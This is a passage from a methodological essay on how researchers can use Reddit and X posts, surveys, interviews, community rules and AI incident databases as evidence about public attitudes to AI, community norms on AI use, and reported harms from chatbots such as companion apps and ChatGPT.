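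Because the windows can overlap, one period of negative talk can also affect the results for two releases. The gap between Claude 4.1 and Claude 4.5 was exactly as long as Anthropic's window, so the same 2,695 posts served as "after" for the first and "before" for the second. Talk that became more negative in those weeks, for any reason, would count against Claude 4.1 and, if it then returned to normal, in favour of Claude 4.5.

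The composition effect is also a problem, and it could be large enough to explain the shift in sentiment after GPT-5's release. Suppose that posts before the release matched the study-wide averages of 38% negative and 20% positive, that regular posters carried on as before, and that all 1,518 additional posts after the release were complaints. The negative share would then rise by 10.3 points and the positive share would fall by 3.3, almost exactly the changes the researchers found. In reality, some regular posters surely did change their minds, and not every additional post was a complaint. But the figures are consistent with GPT-5 having drawn complaints from people who seldom post without changing the opinions of those who post regularly. For DeepSeek R1, the number of earlier posts, 119, is only about 5% of the number of later ones, so the comparison is between a small group of early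 followers and a large group of new posters.

A researcher could subtract the change in posts about other companies' chatbots over the same weeks, to remove anything that affected them all. But rival forums are an imperfect comparison, because a user who leaves ChatGPT in anger may go straight to r/ClaudeAI and praise its model. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis around dates when nobody released anything and see how often a shift of six or ten points turns up. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found statistically significant shifts for 17 of 35 releases, when chance alone would produce about two. But they note that their tests treat posts as independent, although the same people post repeatedly and in bursts, so some of the 17 may be ordinary fluctuations.

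### The protest over GPT-4o

The reaction to GPT-5 also included a protest on X. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and many users objected under the hashtag #Keep4o. The company restored it as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two people read and coded every post.

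About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work; 6% did both. One user wrote that a companion called Rui was no longer himself without the old model. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a heavy blow. Nearly 60% of the posts did not fit any of the study's ten categories.

Lai also asked why private grievances became a public campaign. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely to demand rights or fair treatment (27.7%) than posts that didn't (14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 52%. In the abstract, Lai calls the removal of choice "a key catalyst", which goes beyond this evidence. Elsewhere, Lai describes the results as associations and warns that 31 posts is a small sample. The two measures also overlap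 in meaning, because complaining that OpenAI forced a change on you is close to claiming a right to choose.

The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. More importantly, the hashtag selected people who wanted GPT-4o back, so the corpus can show why protesters were upset but not how common that reaction was among ChatGPT users. The Reddit study, which didn't select for protest, found the same two complaints, lost companionship and broken workflows, among the themes that grew after GPT-5.

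A nine-day corpus also makes the protest look like a reaction to one event. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, by which time OpenAI had permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever one the user had picked. Posters were therefore objecting to changes in the service even while GPT-4o was nominally available. They also asked companies to follow particular procedures when changing or retiring models. Wu left out replies and reposts, which suits a study of people's reasons but omits the exchanges in which protesters persuaded or corrected one another.

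Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations through GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times each. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies. Empathy averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference chance could explain. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

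The test is weak evidence that the users were wrong. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5 that users were complaining about. Their GPT-4o may also have differed from the users' version. Wu notes that the last fixed version OpenAI offers to developers dates from November 2024, while ChatGPT went on to use a later one. All three models scored close to 9, which left the scale little room to show a difference. A scripted ten-turn conversation also lacks the months of shared history that made the old model feel familiar. The posts remain good evidence that a group of users felt a loss. The test suggests that "empathy" may be the wrong word for what they lost, which could be a writing style or a habit.

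### What interviews added

Researchers can learn what people mean by their words by asking them. Anthis and colleagues built topic models from their collection of newspaper articles and from tweets by verified accounts, then used the topics as prompts in interviews with people who work in AI. Their software represented single words as vectors, and they described each topic by the five words nearest to it. For example, the news topic they labelled "Bias" had the words "discrimination", "racial", "stereotypes", "unconscious" and "racism".

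The topic model's list shows that newspapers discuss bias in AI, but not whom people blame for it. Most interviewees blamed the data. One said there was "no such thing as bias in an AI", because a system only reflects what people feed it. A developer argued that only those who know how the data are processed could remove the bias, and another told his peers to stop using bad data as an excuse. Anyone who wants AI companies to fix bias will need to know about this disagreement.

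The interviews also showed people changing how they described AI to suit the listener. A woman who worked with AI told her family that she sold data, and a data scientist told his family that he did something like software engineering. A corpus of public text contains only the descriptions people chose to make public. Interviewees were often undecided about whether AI is more like a tool or a colleague. One was both amazed and frightened by the same system, and a stance classifier would have to give that person a single label. Another had decided to have humanlike conversations only with humans, and might never have posted about it.

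From the interviews, Anthis and colleagues identified four difficulties that lead people to use a frame: the speed of change, explaining AI to outsiders, assigning responsibility for harm, and weighing conflicting goals. They also describe three debates that appear in both the texts and the interviews: whether developers should build AI from expert rules or let it learn from data, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

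The researchers used the topics to guide the interviews, so the two aren't independent evidence. The interviewees also can't explain what journalists or tweeters meant. They were AI professionals whom the researchers found through LinkedIn events, and three-quarters were men, so the interviews are better evidence of how insiders think than of how the public does.

The researchers interviewed 30 people in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and report that worry about the pace of change became more common. This finding is open to the same doubt as the tweets about ChatGPT, because 14 of the 27 were new participants. The other 13 took part both times, so researchers can follow how individuals' answers changed. One of them, a salesman of AI tools, said in 2021 that no one was fully accountable for such systems because so many people had built parts of them. Two years later he said that a computer was only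 as biased as its data. A researcher could ask him whether he had changed his mind or was stressing a different part of the same view, which is seldom possible with people who post tweets.

### Setting posts beside surveys

If posts track public opinion, they should move with surveys that ask a comparable question at the same time. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) provides an unusually detailed survey series. Since April 2024, an automated system has asked 11 new American adults a day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, it had collected 8,551 answers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Support rose until about April 2025, then fell more than twice as fast as it had risen.

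The respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they are not a perfect sample of the country. But the system picks them at random each day from the same pool of about 90,000 people, so angry people do not become overrepresented during a week of public anger, as they would on Reddit. The pool itself may change slowly over the years.

The Reddit trends don't match this curve well. Support in the survey was falling in the autumn of 2025, just when positive posts about Anthropic's models began to outnumber negative ones. Average support also stayed above zero throughout, while negative posts in the Reddit forums far outnumbered positive ones. Both sources could be right, because they measure opinions about different things. A programmer can love Claude Code and want AI development to slow down. The #Keep4o protesters were furious with OpenAI because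 they were fond of one of its models. A stance classifier would count many of them as hostile to the company, but that wouldn't show what they think of AI in general.

Survey and Twitter findings also differ on individualism. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found more negative tweets from individualistic countries, but they cite survey research in the United States in which more individualistic people were more positive about AI. Both findings may be true, because the survey compared individuals within one country, whereas the Twitter study gave everyone in a country the same individualism score. Individualistic people could be keener on AI than their neighbours in every country, even if individualistic countries are more critical on the whole. Inferring the traits of individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy.

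The people quoted most in public debate also differ from the public in their views. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 100 influential people in AI, taken from *Time* magazine interviews, with those of 330 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits and talked more about regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the talk of regulation seemed to deflect attention from making money, but a comparison of stated views can't reveal motives. The researchers also collected the two groups' views differently. They asked the public to list hopes and fears, but extracted the influential figures' views from interviews that journalists had tailored to each person's work.

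Comparing posts with survey answers more closely requires the same question, the same country and the same months. The Chinese study that combined Weibo posts with a survey came close on subject and country, but it surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether posts and answers changed together. Jones publishes anonymised survey answers as they arrive, so a researcher could compare them with dated posts by Americans about whether AI development should continue. Even if the trends in posts and answers matched perfectly, this would compare only averages. To learn whether people post what they think, researchers would have to ask survey respondents for permission to read their posts. They would then also have answers from respondents who never post.

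## Finding norms in how communities argue about AI use

A community's norms about AI are more specific than its support for or opposition to AI development. They cover which uses of AI members may make and what happens to those who go too far. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that leave many decisions to their users. Early in 2026, Bluesky's developers had released an AI tool for building personal feeds, and the tool's account soon became the second most blocked on the network. News reports attributed this to Bluesky's users being anti-AI. But when asked about seven uses of AI, from correcting a post's grammar to writing the post from bullet points, the interviewees set conditions that varied from one use to the next, so a single label such as "anti-AI" would not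 capture their views.

### Signs of a norm

If a member of an illustrators' forum writes "I can't stand AI art", that is weak evidence of a norm, because the comment may only express personal taste. The evidence is stronger when someone treats other people as bound by an expectation.

Written rules are the easiest sign of a norm to find, but moderators write them, sometimes without consulting anybody, and members may ignore them. Corrections from other members show that someone besides the moderators takes the rule seriously. A reply such as "label this as AI or take it down" is a small sanction, so it comes close to showing that a norm is in force. If the offender then adds the label, both sides recognise the expectation, but if the offender asks "since when?" and others agree, the norm is in dispute.

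Excuses and justifications are especially useful because they come from people who have something to lose. An illustrator who writes "I know we don't do AI here, but my hands were too sore to draw" admits that the norm exists and asks for an exemption. *SCENE* (2026), on recognising norms in group chats, cites a study by Beadle, Warner and Vasek whose title quotes an apology from a user who was "getting downvoted" (receiving votes against a post) and felt terrible about it. Such an apology shows that the user felt the disapproval.

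The last sign of a norm is voluntary disclosure. Writing "No AI used" under a drawing makes sense only if the artist expects viewers to care. But people also consider how admitting AI use could affect them. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists considerations including whether readers could detect the AI anyway, whether they would think less of the writer, and how often other writers disclose. Many people will therefore keep quiet where disapproval is strong, so a forum with a strict norm against AI may contain fewer admissions of using it than a more tolerant forum.

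### What people do and what they think they ought to do

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. So far, "norm" has meant only the injunctive kind. The two kinds can conflict. If most students in a class use ChatGPT for their essays but most also think this is wrong, a researcher who measured only use would wrongly conclude that the class accepts it.

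The machine-written Reddit comments that La Cava and colleagues detected are descriptive evidence. The highest monthly share came from a forum for teenagers, and one for science questions reached 6.3%, but none of the discussion forums, such as r/politics, passed 1.3%. Machine-written comments were also rare in forums about suicide and mental health. La Cava and colleagues suggest that community norms help explain this. That may be right, but someone in a crisis may also write without a chatbot because they are in a hurry, and frequencies alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

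Researchers can observe disapproval directly by giving people a way to punish. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid people in Britain to count emojis in five pictures. Some could press a button to see an AI system's answer. Another 491 people, chosen to represent the UK population, each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying part of a worker's £1 bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p. On average, they spent about 7p to destroy 36% of the bonus when the worker had relied on the AI for all five pictures. Some people in games like this destroy money without any grievance, so the better evidence of disapproval is that participants destroyed more when the worker had used AI more.

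Workers who reported not using the AI lost more than workers whom the record showed not using it. If readers online react similarly, saying "no AI used" may attract suspicion as well as approval. The experiment is limited evidence of a norm. Each participant judged 13 cases that differed mainly in how much AI the worker had used, which may have encouraged them to treat the cases differently. Envy could also explain the punishment, and the experiment doesn't show whether the punishers thought other people shared their disapproval.

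### What written rules reveal

Published rules are the one sign of a community's norms that researchers can count across a whole platform. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the published rules of Reddit communities in July 2023 and November 2024 and used a language model to find those about AI. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1%, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The overall share is small partly because more than two-thirds of the subreddits had no published rules.

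The wider 2024 collection contained 4,458 AI rules. About 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions, and 18% required posters to disclose it. One community, for example, allows AI-written salsa recipes if the poster makes the salsa and posts a real photo of it. The most common reasons given were low quality (13% of all rules), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Only 3% mentioned ethics. This suggests that moderators mostly want to protect the standard of posts, although "low effort" may also be easier to write in a rule than an argument about artists' rights.

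Some of these norms are older than generative AI. In forums about celebrities, 77% of the AI rules covered "fakes", which mostly meant heavily edited photographs. Moderators there seem to have extended an existing norm against doctored pictures to ones made with AI.

Support forums were less likely than other subreddits to have AI rules, making up 4.4% of the subreddits with such a rule and 10.3% of those with only other rules. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that their members may simply agree with one another. Moderators usually write a rule after an incident, and a community that has never disagreed about AI doesn't need one, even if its members dislike AI. Rule counts are therefore better evidence of where AI has caused conflict than of where people feel most strongly about it.

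The wording of a rule can reveal more about a community's norms than the fact that the rule exists. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI companions, requires posts to be at least 95% human-written outside designated threads. This suggests that members accept AI as a partner but want to hear from one another. Nobody can reliably tell whether a post is 94% or 96% human-written, so the figure serves more as an expectation than as a strict test.

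The forum also bans talk of whether AI is sentient or conscious. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote the moderators' explanation that such talk "tends to derail what the community is about". The ban shows that the moderators find the argument disruptive, but it doesn't show whether they or the members believe AI is sentient or conscious.

Members' posts also contain signs of unwritten norms. Some members admit that their companion is "just" code before declaring their love. They make this excuse before anybody has objected, probably because they expect outsiders to disapprove. One member wondered how other people's companions had come to want a relationship, and did not want to force it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this as a sign that users instinctively apply ideas about consent to AI, but the post shows only that one member did. A researcher would need to see others approve of such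 restraint, or criticise somebody who lacked it, before calling it a norm of the forum.

### Deciding together what is real

Members can enforce a ban on AI content only if they can recognise it. In r/RealOrAI, users post pictures, videos and sound clips and work out together whether AI made them. The forum's rules require anyone who calls something AI-generated to explain why. Elmas (2026) collected 7,945 posts and 288,277 comments from the forum for *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges the others to guess it. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the community's verdict and publishes the answer if the submitter has supplied it.

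In 285 posts with both a community verdict and a known answer, the community was right 72.3% of the time. Guessing "real" every time would have been right 58% of the time. Of the 150 items the community judged to be AI, 55 were real, and it missed 24 AI items. Over the year that Elmas analysed, the odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. The community probably also got better at spotting AI items, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

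These error rates probably don't apply to ordinary forums, because submitters may choose items that they expect to fool people. But the bias towards suspicion means that counting accusations could badly overestimate how much AI content a forum receives. A comment such as "AI slop, delete this" is good evidence that the commenter believes in a norm against AI, but much weaker evidence that the poster broke it.

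About 70% of the reasoning in comments relied on how an item looked or sounded, and only 4% on tracing it to its source, which is more reliable. Because the forum requires a reason, some commenters may have made up their minds first and then looked for a flaw, such as a strange hand, to justify their view.

### Questions that come without an excuse

Some evidence about norms comes from what people feel no need to defend. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, studied 122,506 conversations from 80 subreddits about art, design and AI tools, dated April 2022 to February 2025. They read a sample of 900, then had a language model sort the rest. Of the 810 sampled conversations that were about AI, 46% concerned practical matters such as writing prompts and fixing errors, and 11.5% concerned ethics and responsible use.

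The people whose practical questions Liu and colleagues quote do not apologise for using AI. One wants to keep a face consistent between images, and another wants to combine two pieces of software. This suggests that people in a forum for an image generator do not need to defend using one. It is weak evidence about illustrators elsewhere, because forums attract different people. Practical talk made up an average of 59% of conversations in forums devoted to particular AI tools and 43% in general creative forums.

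Counting conversations about ethics doesn't measure norms about AI use, either. Of the 93 such conversations in the sample, 36 were about AI's impact on areas such as jobs, creative work and education. Another 17 were about misuse and safety, including complaints that safety measures spoiled a chatbot's fiction. Those complaints express a view about how the company should behave, not how fellow users should.

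Many disclosures in these forums are also responses to requests. Bots ask people who post a ChatGPT screenshot or a generated image to reply with the prompt they used. Complying with such a request is weaker evidence of a shared expectation than sharing a prompt unasked. The bots also affected the measurement. When Liu and colleagues tested language models as classifiers, including the bots' comments raised accuracy from 56% to 81%, partly because the bots' standard messages tend to appear under particular kinds of post.

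### From talk to action

A community may condemn AI without doing anything about it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, using 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dated November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose, support or debate AI, and four discuss AI in general. A search for known tools and actions found 23,913 posts, and a language model classified 3,312 of them as describing an action against AI. The actions included protecting artwork from use in AI training, blocking automated data collection, detecting AI-written text, boycotts and legal complaints.

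A post counted toward the 3,312 if it proposed, shared or announced an action, asked how to carry it out, or discussed it in substance, so the figure is not the number of times somebody acted. More than a quarter of these posts came from the general AI forums and were about detecting AI text, and about four in ten of those mentioned schoolwork. Some of them may come from students worried about a detector rather than people acting against AI. In the small harassment and pressure category, seven of the 12 posts from pro-AI forums described harassment that their side had received.

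Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by reading whole threads, including the comments. Of 465 threads that discussed nine selected tools, 57 contained a claim that somebody had used one. Accepting these claims without checking them would be the attitudinal fallacy.

The count also misses many actions. After checking 2,000 random posts that their search had passed over, the researchers estimated that it had found nearly all the posts about some well-known tools but only 9% of those about opting out of AI training. People also take actions without posting about them. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which handles web traffic, had chosen to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies, but the 3,312 posts contain only 140 mentions of tools for blocking them. Few people would write about changing a setting, which takes only a moment.

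The count is better evidence of which actions a community thinks worth discussing and what it thinks of them. In the anti-AI forums, 31% of posts about technical countermeasures urged people to use them. In the pro-AI forums, 22% (14 posts) criticised them. Six of these questioned whether the tools worked, two said that artists were free to use them, and none opposed using them in principle. Fourteen posts are too few to establish a norm, but they suggest that some people on both sides accept that artists may protect their work. A comparison of stances would not have shown this.

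Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people who post about action are more hostile than others. They called a post toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. People who had posted about an action had three times the odds of having also posted something toxic. Adjusting for the number of posts reduced the odds ratio to 1.41, since people who post a lot have more chances to do both. Adjusting for each person's main forum as well reduced it to 0.69, so among people with the same main forum and a similar number of posts, those who had posted about an action were less likely to have posted something toxic.

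Reddit forums whose toxic posts more often attacked AI's supporters also discussed technical countermeasures more often. Concluding from this that abusive members take action would be the ecological fallacy. Both measures come from posts, so the comparison links hostile talk only to talk about action. To link either to action itself, a researcher would need records from outside Reddit, such as website settings.

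### What moderators take out of the record

Moderators decide which of these signs a researcher gets to see. r/aiArt, a forum for AI-generated pictures, forbids members to question whether an image was made with AI. A researcher who hadn't read the rules would find few accusations there and might conclude that members don't care how images are made. The ban on sentience talk in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also makes members appear to have no opinion on whether their companions are conscious. Some get close to the subject anyway, including one who described regularly questioning a companion about its "true existence" and the code behind its answers. The same forum asks members to report problems instead of confronting each other, so many corrections presumably happen in messages to moderators, which no corpus will include.

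Some communities exclude people as well as topics. In 2023, the moderators of an anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Agreement in such a forum is partly a result of who is allowed in, so the lack of dissent is not evidence that members persuaded one another.

Removing posts can change comparisons between forums too. Zhang and colleagues rated 30.0% of posts toxic in the forums devoted to the conflict over AI and 4.4% in the general ones, after discarding posts that moderators had removed or authors had deleted. If moderators in the general forums remove insults more quickly, their removals account for some of that gap. The researchers note that they did not match the two groups of forums on moderation.

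Talk about norms can also fall for reasons unrelated to people's views. During the 2023 protest against Reddit's charges for data access, conversations about AI ethics in the creative forums fell from 411 in April to 196 in June. Opinions about copyright are unlikely to have changed that much in two months.

Before interpreting silence on a topic, a researcher should therefore find out what the rules were at the time and when they changed. If a topic disappears in the week moderators ban it, the ban is the likely cause. Checking neighbouring forums also helps, because bans on AI content often push the discussion into communities devoted to AI. Lloyd and colleagues suggest comparing similar communities that chose different rules. Researchers can also interview moderators, who are often the only people who have read the removed posts.

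## Personal accounts and incident reports as evidence of consequences

Posts that moderators leave up often include claims about how AI has affected the writer. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a member of the companion forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who credited a chatbot with easing their anxiety and greatly improving their relationships with people. The member is the best judge of whether they feel less anxious, but friends and family might disagree that the relationships improved. It is also uncertain whether the chatbot caused either change.

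### What people say and what they do

In *Talk Is Cheap*, the sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) coined the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do from what they say, and argued that many interview and survey researchers routinely commit it. People work out what to do in particular situations and with others, whereas an interviewer questions one person outside those situations. Jerolmack and Khan think ethnographers, who spend time with people and watch them, deal better with the gap between talk and action.

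What people say they do can differ from what they actually do, as the sociologist Richard LaPiere showed in a classic study. In the early 1930s he travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. Public talk about AI probably differs from behaviour in similar ways. Someone who vows on Reddit to cancel ChatGPT may still be paying for it a month later, and a lawyer who writes that she checks every citation a chatbot gives her may check only the first few.

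One reply to Jerolmack and Khan is that talk is also action, and researchers can study it as such. *Using Interviews to Understand Why* (Small and Cook, 2021) traces this position to C. Wright Mills, who in 1940 proposed studying the vocabulary people use to express their motives. A member who announces an engagement to a chatbot is asking for congratulations and perhaps defying people who would laugh. Researchers can study the announcement as an act of this kind without committing the fallacy, which is to treat the post as a record of how the member lives. *Reassessing the Problem* (Cerulo, 2014) also calls for a more moderate version of the critique.

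Small and Cook think researchers should use people's accounts as evidence of what they did, as well as studying the wording, because some things are hard to learn any other way. An observer can't see a decision not to act, such as a teacher's decision never to try ChatGPT. People also change their behaviour in front of those who have power over them. If an employee hides a chatbot window whenever the manager walks past, a researcher would get a more accurate picture from a frank conversation than from watching the office.

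But Small and Cook are cautious about accounts. They divide the question of whether people do what they say into several: whether people believe what they say, did what they report, would do what they predict, and acted for their stated reasons. They list five problems with the reasons people give: people may lie, misremember, make themselves sound more reasonable than they were, claim an intention they never had, or give one motive when there were several.

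Faulty memory and self-presentation could affect the stories that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI tell when they introduce themselves. Many stress that they never looked for a companion, and that love grew out of a writing project or some other practical use. That may well be true, but a member may also have forgotten an earlier curiosity, or may prefer a story that doesn't make them look desperate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret these stories partly as a way for members to present themselves as rational people. The researchers also used the posts to count how such relationships begin, so inaccurate stories could skew their numbers.

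### What 1,506 popular posts can show

To get those numbers, the researchers gave the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts to Claude Sonnet 4 with 19 classifiers. Each classifier asked about one matter, such as the benefits a post reported, the harms, or the stage of the relationship. The smaller model that checked this work also agreed only moderately on questions with a single answer, where the two models' labels had a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be perfect agreement). The main results, as shares of all the posts, were these:

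| What the post described | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Clear net benefit to the writer's life | 25.4% |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% |
| A mixture of benefit and harm | 2.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |
| A relationship that began unintentionally | 10.2% |
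| A relationship the writer sought | 6.5% |

Most posts don't mention most of these matters. Fewer than a third assessed the companion's overall effect, and about 83% of those described a net benefit. The researchers write that relationships with AI rarely begin intentionally, but only 16.7% of posts mentioned how the relationship began, and about four in ten of those described a deliberate search.

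It is also a mistake to assume that something is absent from a person's life because their post doesn't mention it. In their overview, Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that 71.0% report no negative effects and that 72.1% of users are single. In their detailed results, the first figure covers posts that mentioned no harm, and the second includes posts that mentioned no human partner. Someone sharing a holiday picture of their AI companion could have a husband and no particular reason to mention him.

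The labels also involve judgement. One member compared losing a companion to the death of a good friend, and added that the relationship was not unhealthy. Pataranutaporn and colleagues use this post to illustrate both the therapeutic value of companions and dependency on them. Both readings are reasonable, and neither model's labels can show which is right. Labelling errors matter most in the rare categories. Net harm, at 3.0%, amounts to about 45 posts, so a model that wrongly applied that label to 1% of the other posts would add about 15 more.

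Even if every post were labeled correctly, the results would be shares of popular posts, which can differ greatly from shares of users. Suppose a forum's chatbots have helped 500 people and harmed 500. Seven in ten of the harmed people leave without posting, and everyone else writes one post, which leaves 500 happy posts and 150 unhappy ones. Members vote for posts they like, so half of the happy posts but only a fifth of the unhappy ones reach the top-ranked sample. That sample contains 250 happy posts and 30 unhappy ones, a ratio of about eight to one.

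In the real study, the ratio of net benefit to net harm was 8.5 to one. That result could occur even if companions harm as many people as they help. It could also occur if they harm hardly anyone and people in trouble write more often than contented people do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss people who had bad experiences and left, and that positive stories may be overrepresented because the forum welcomes them. Some members also leave because outsiders harass them, so departures aren't a reliable sign that companions cause harm.

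The choice of forum affects the findings in the same way. Posts mentioned ChatGPT as the companion far more often (36.7%) than the companion app Replika (1.6%). The researchers suggest that people may value ChatGPT's abilities, but also that Replika's users may gather in r/replika instead.

### Figures with a denominator

Estimating how common an effect is requires knowing the size of the group the cases come from. Chatbot companies have this information because they know how many people use their products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly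 800 million weekly users, this amounts to about 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

The forum's figure for emotional dependency, 9.5%, is more than 60 times OpenAI's figure for attachment. Both could be right, because the forum's figure is a share of popular posts about loving a chatbot, while OpenAI's is a share of users, including people who only want practical help such as a recipe.

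OpenAI notes that false positives are a problem for its detector, as they are for detectors of machine-written text. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The detector also misses some real cases. Outsiders can't check either kind of error because only OpenAI holds the conversations, and it has an interest in low numbers. OpenAI's figures are also weekly, so if different people show these signs each week, many more will have shown them over a year.

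The estimates also do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, which would be more than 2.5 million people in a group of 800 million. Many of them would sometimes write to a chatbot while unwell, whether or not it affected their illness. The number of people showing signs of psychosis is useful for deciding how carefully a chatbot should respond to them, but it does not establish what caused those signs.

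### How a news story becomes an incident

Incident collections gather accounts of harm from the news, where journalists have done some checking. The best known is the AI Incident Database, and *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes its procedure. An editor who receives a news story checks that it describes a specific event and some harm or near harm, and asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editor then searches for an existing entry, and adds any further article, lawsuit or regulator's response about the same event to that entry instead of counting it as a new incident. The database records public allegations, and its editors don't rule on whether each one is true.

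The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software groups the world's news articles into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated stories, and write a summary from three of the articles. Of about 1,000 events a day, around ten become entries. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. If newspapers report a death in March and a lawsuit over it in September, the AI Incident Database would normally list one incident and the OECD monitor could easily list two.

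The two collections produce very different totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD monitor averaged more than 300 a month and reached 435 at the start of 2026. Journalists often use such counts as a measure of harm. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer and cited the AI Incident Database's rising totals.

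A count of this kind is the product of three numbers:

entries = harmful events × share that the press reports × share of those that the collection includes

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 to 362. If 10,000 harmful events happened each year and the share recorded in the database rose from 2.33% to 3.62%, the count would have grown by the same amount with no increase in harm. More reporting is a plausible explanation, since newspapers have published many more articles about AI since ChatGPT launched. US airlines must report accidents by law, but no such rule covers AI systems in general, so the database describes its contents as "public incidents".

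Editors' choices affect the third number. Atherton (2026) reports that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo, and that some of the additions came from editors working through older reporting. A researcher who saw only the dates of entry might think AI incidents had suddenly surged in Kosovo. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns, so the latest year's total is likely to grow.

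Even a complete count of harmful events could not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, 55% more incidents would mean about a fifth fewer incidents per use. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure. They also expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and events in the English-language press.

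Researchers can still learn from the entries by comparing them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 48 incidents in which developers or others responded, and compares similar incidents that did and didn't get a response. The paper acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. Its comparisons can suggest what prompts a company to respond, though the patterns may not hold for incidents that never reached the press.

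A single entry can also claim more than its source supports. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records news coverage of a Danish study of psychiatric patients. The entry's machine-written explanation states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers had reported potentially harmful consequences described in patients' notes, but their method couldn't show that chatbots caused them. The AI Incident Database classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events as an "issue", which does not add to its incident count.

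### Chatbots and delusions, from messages to medical records

The Danish study came out of personal accounts. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, Østergaard reasoned that the conversations seem real but few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users, and especially their relatives, have written to Østergaard about their concerns ever since. Newspapers began to report similar stories. Østergaard called on psychiatrists to start by publishing case reports.

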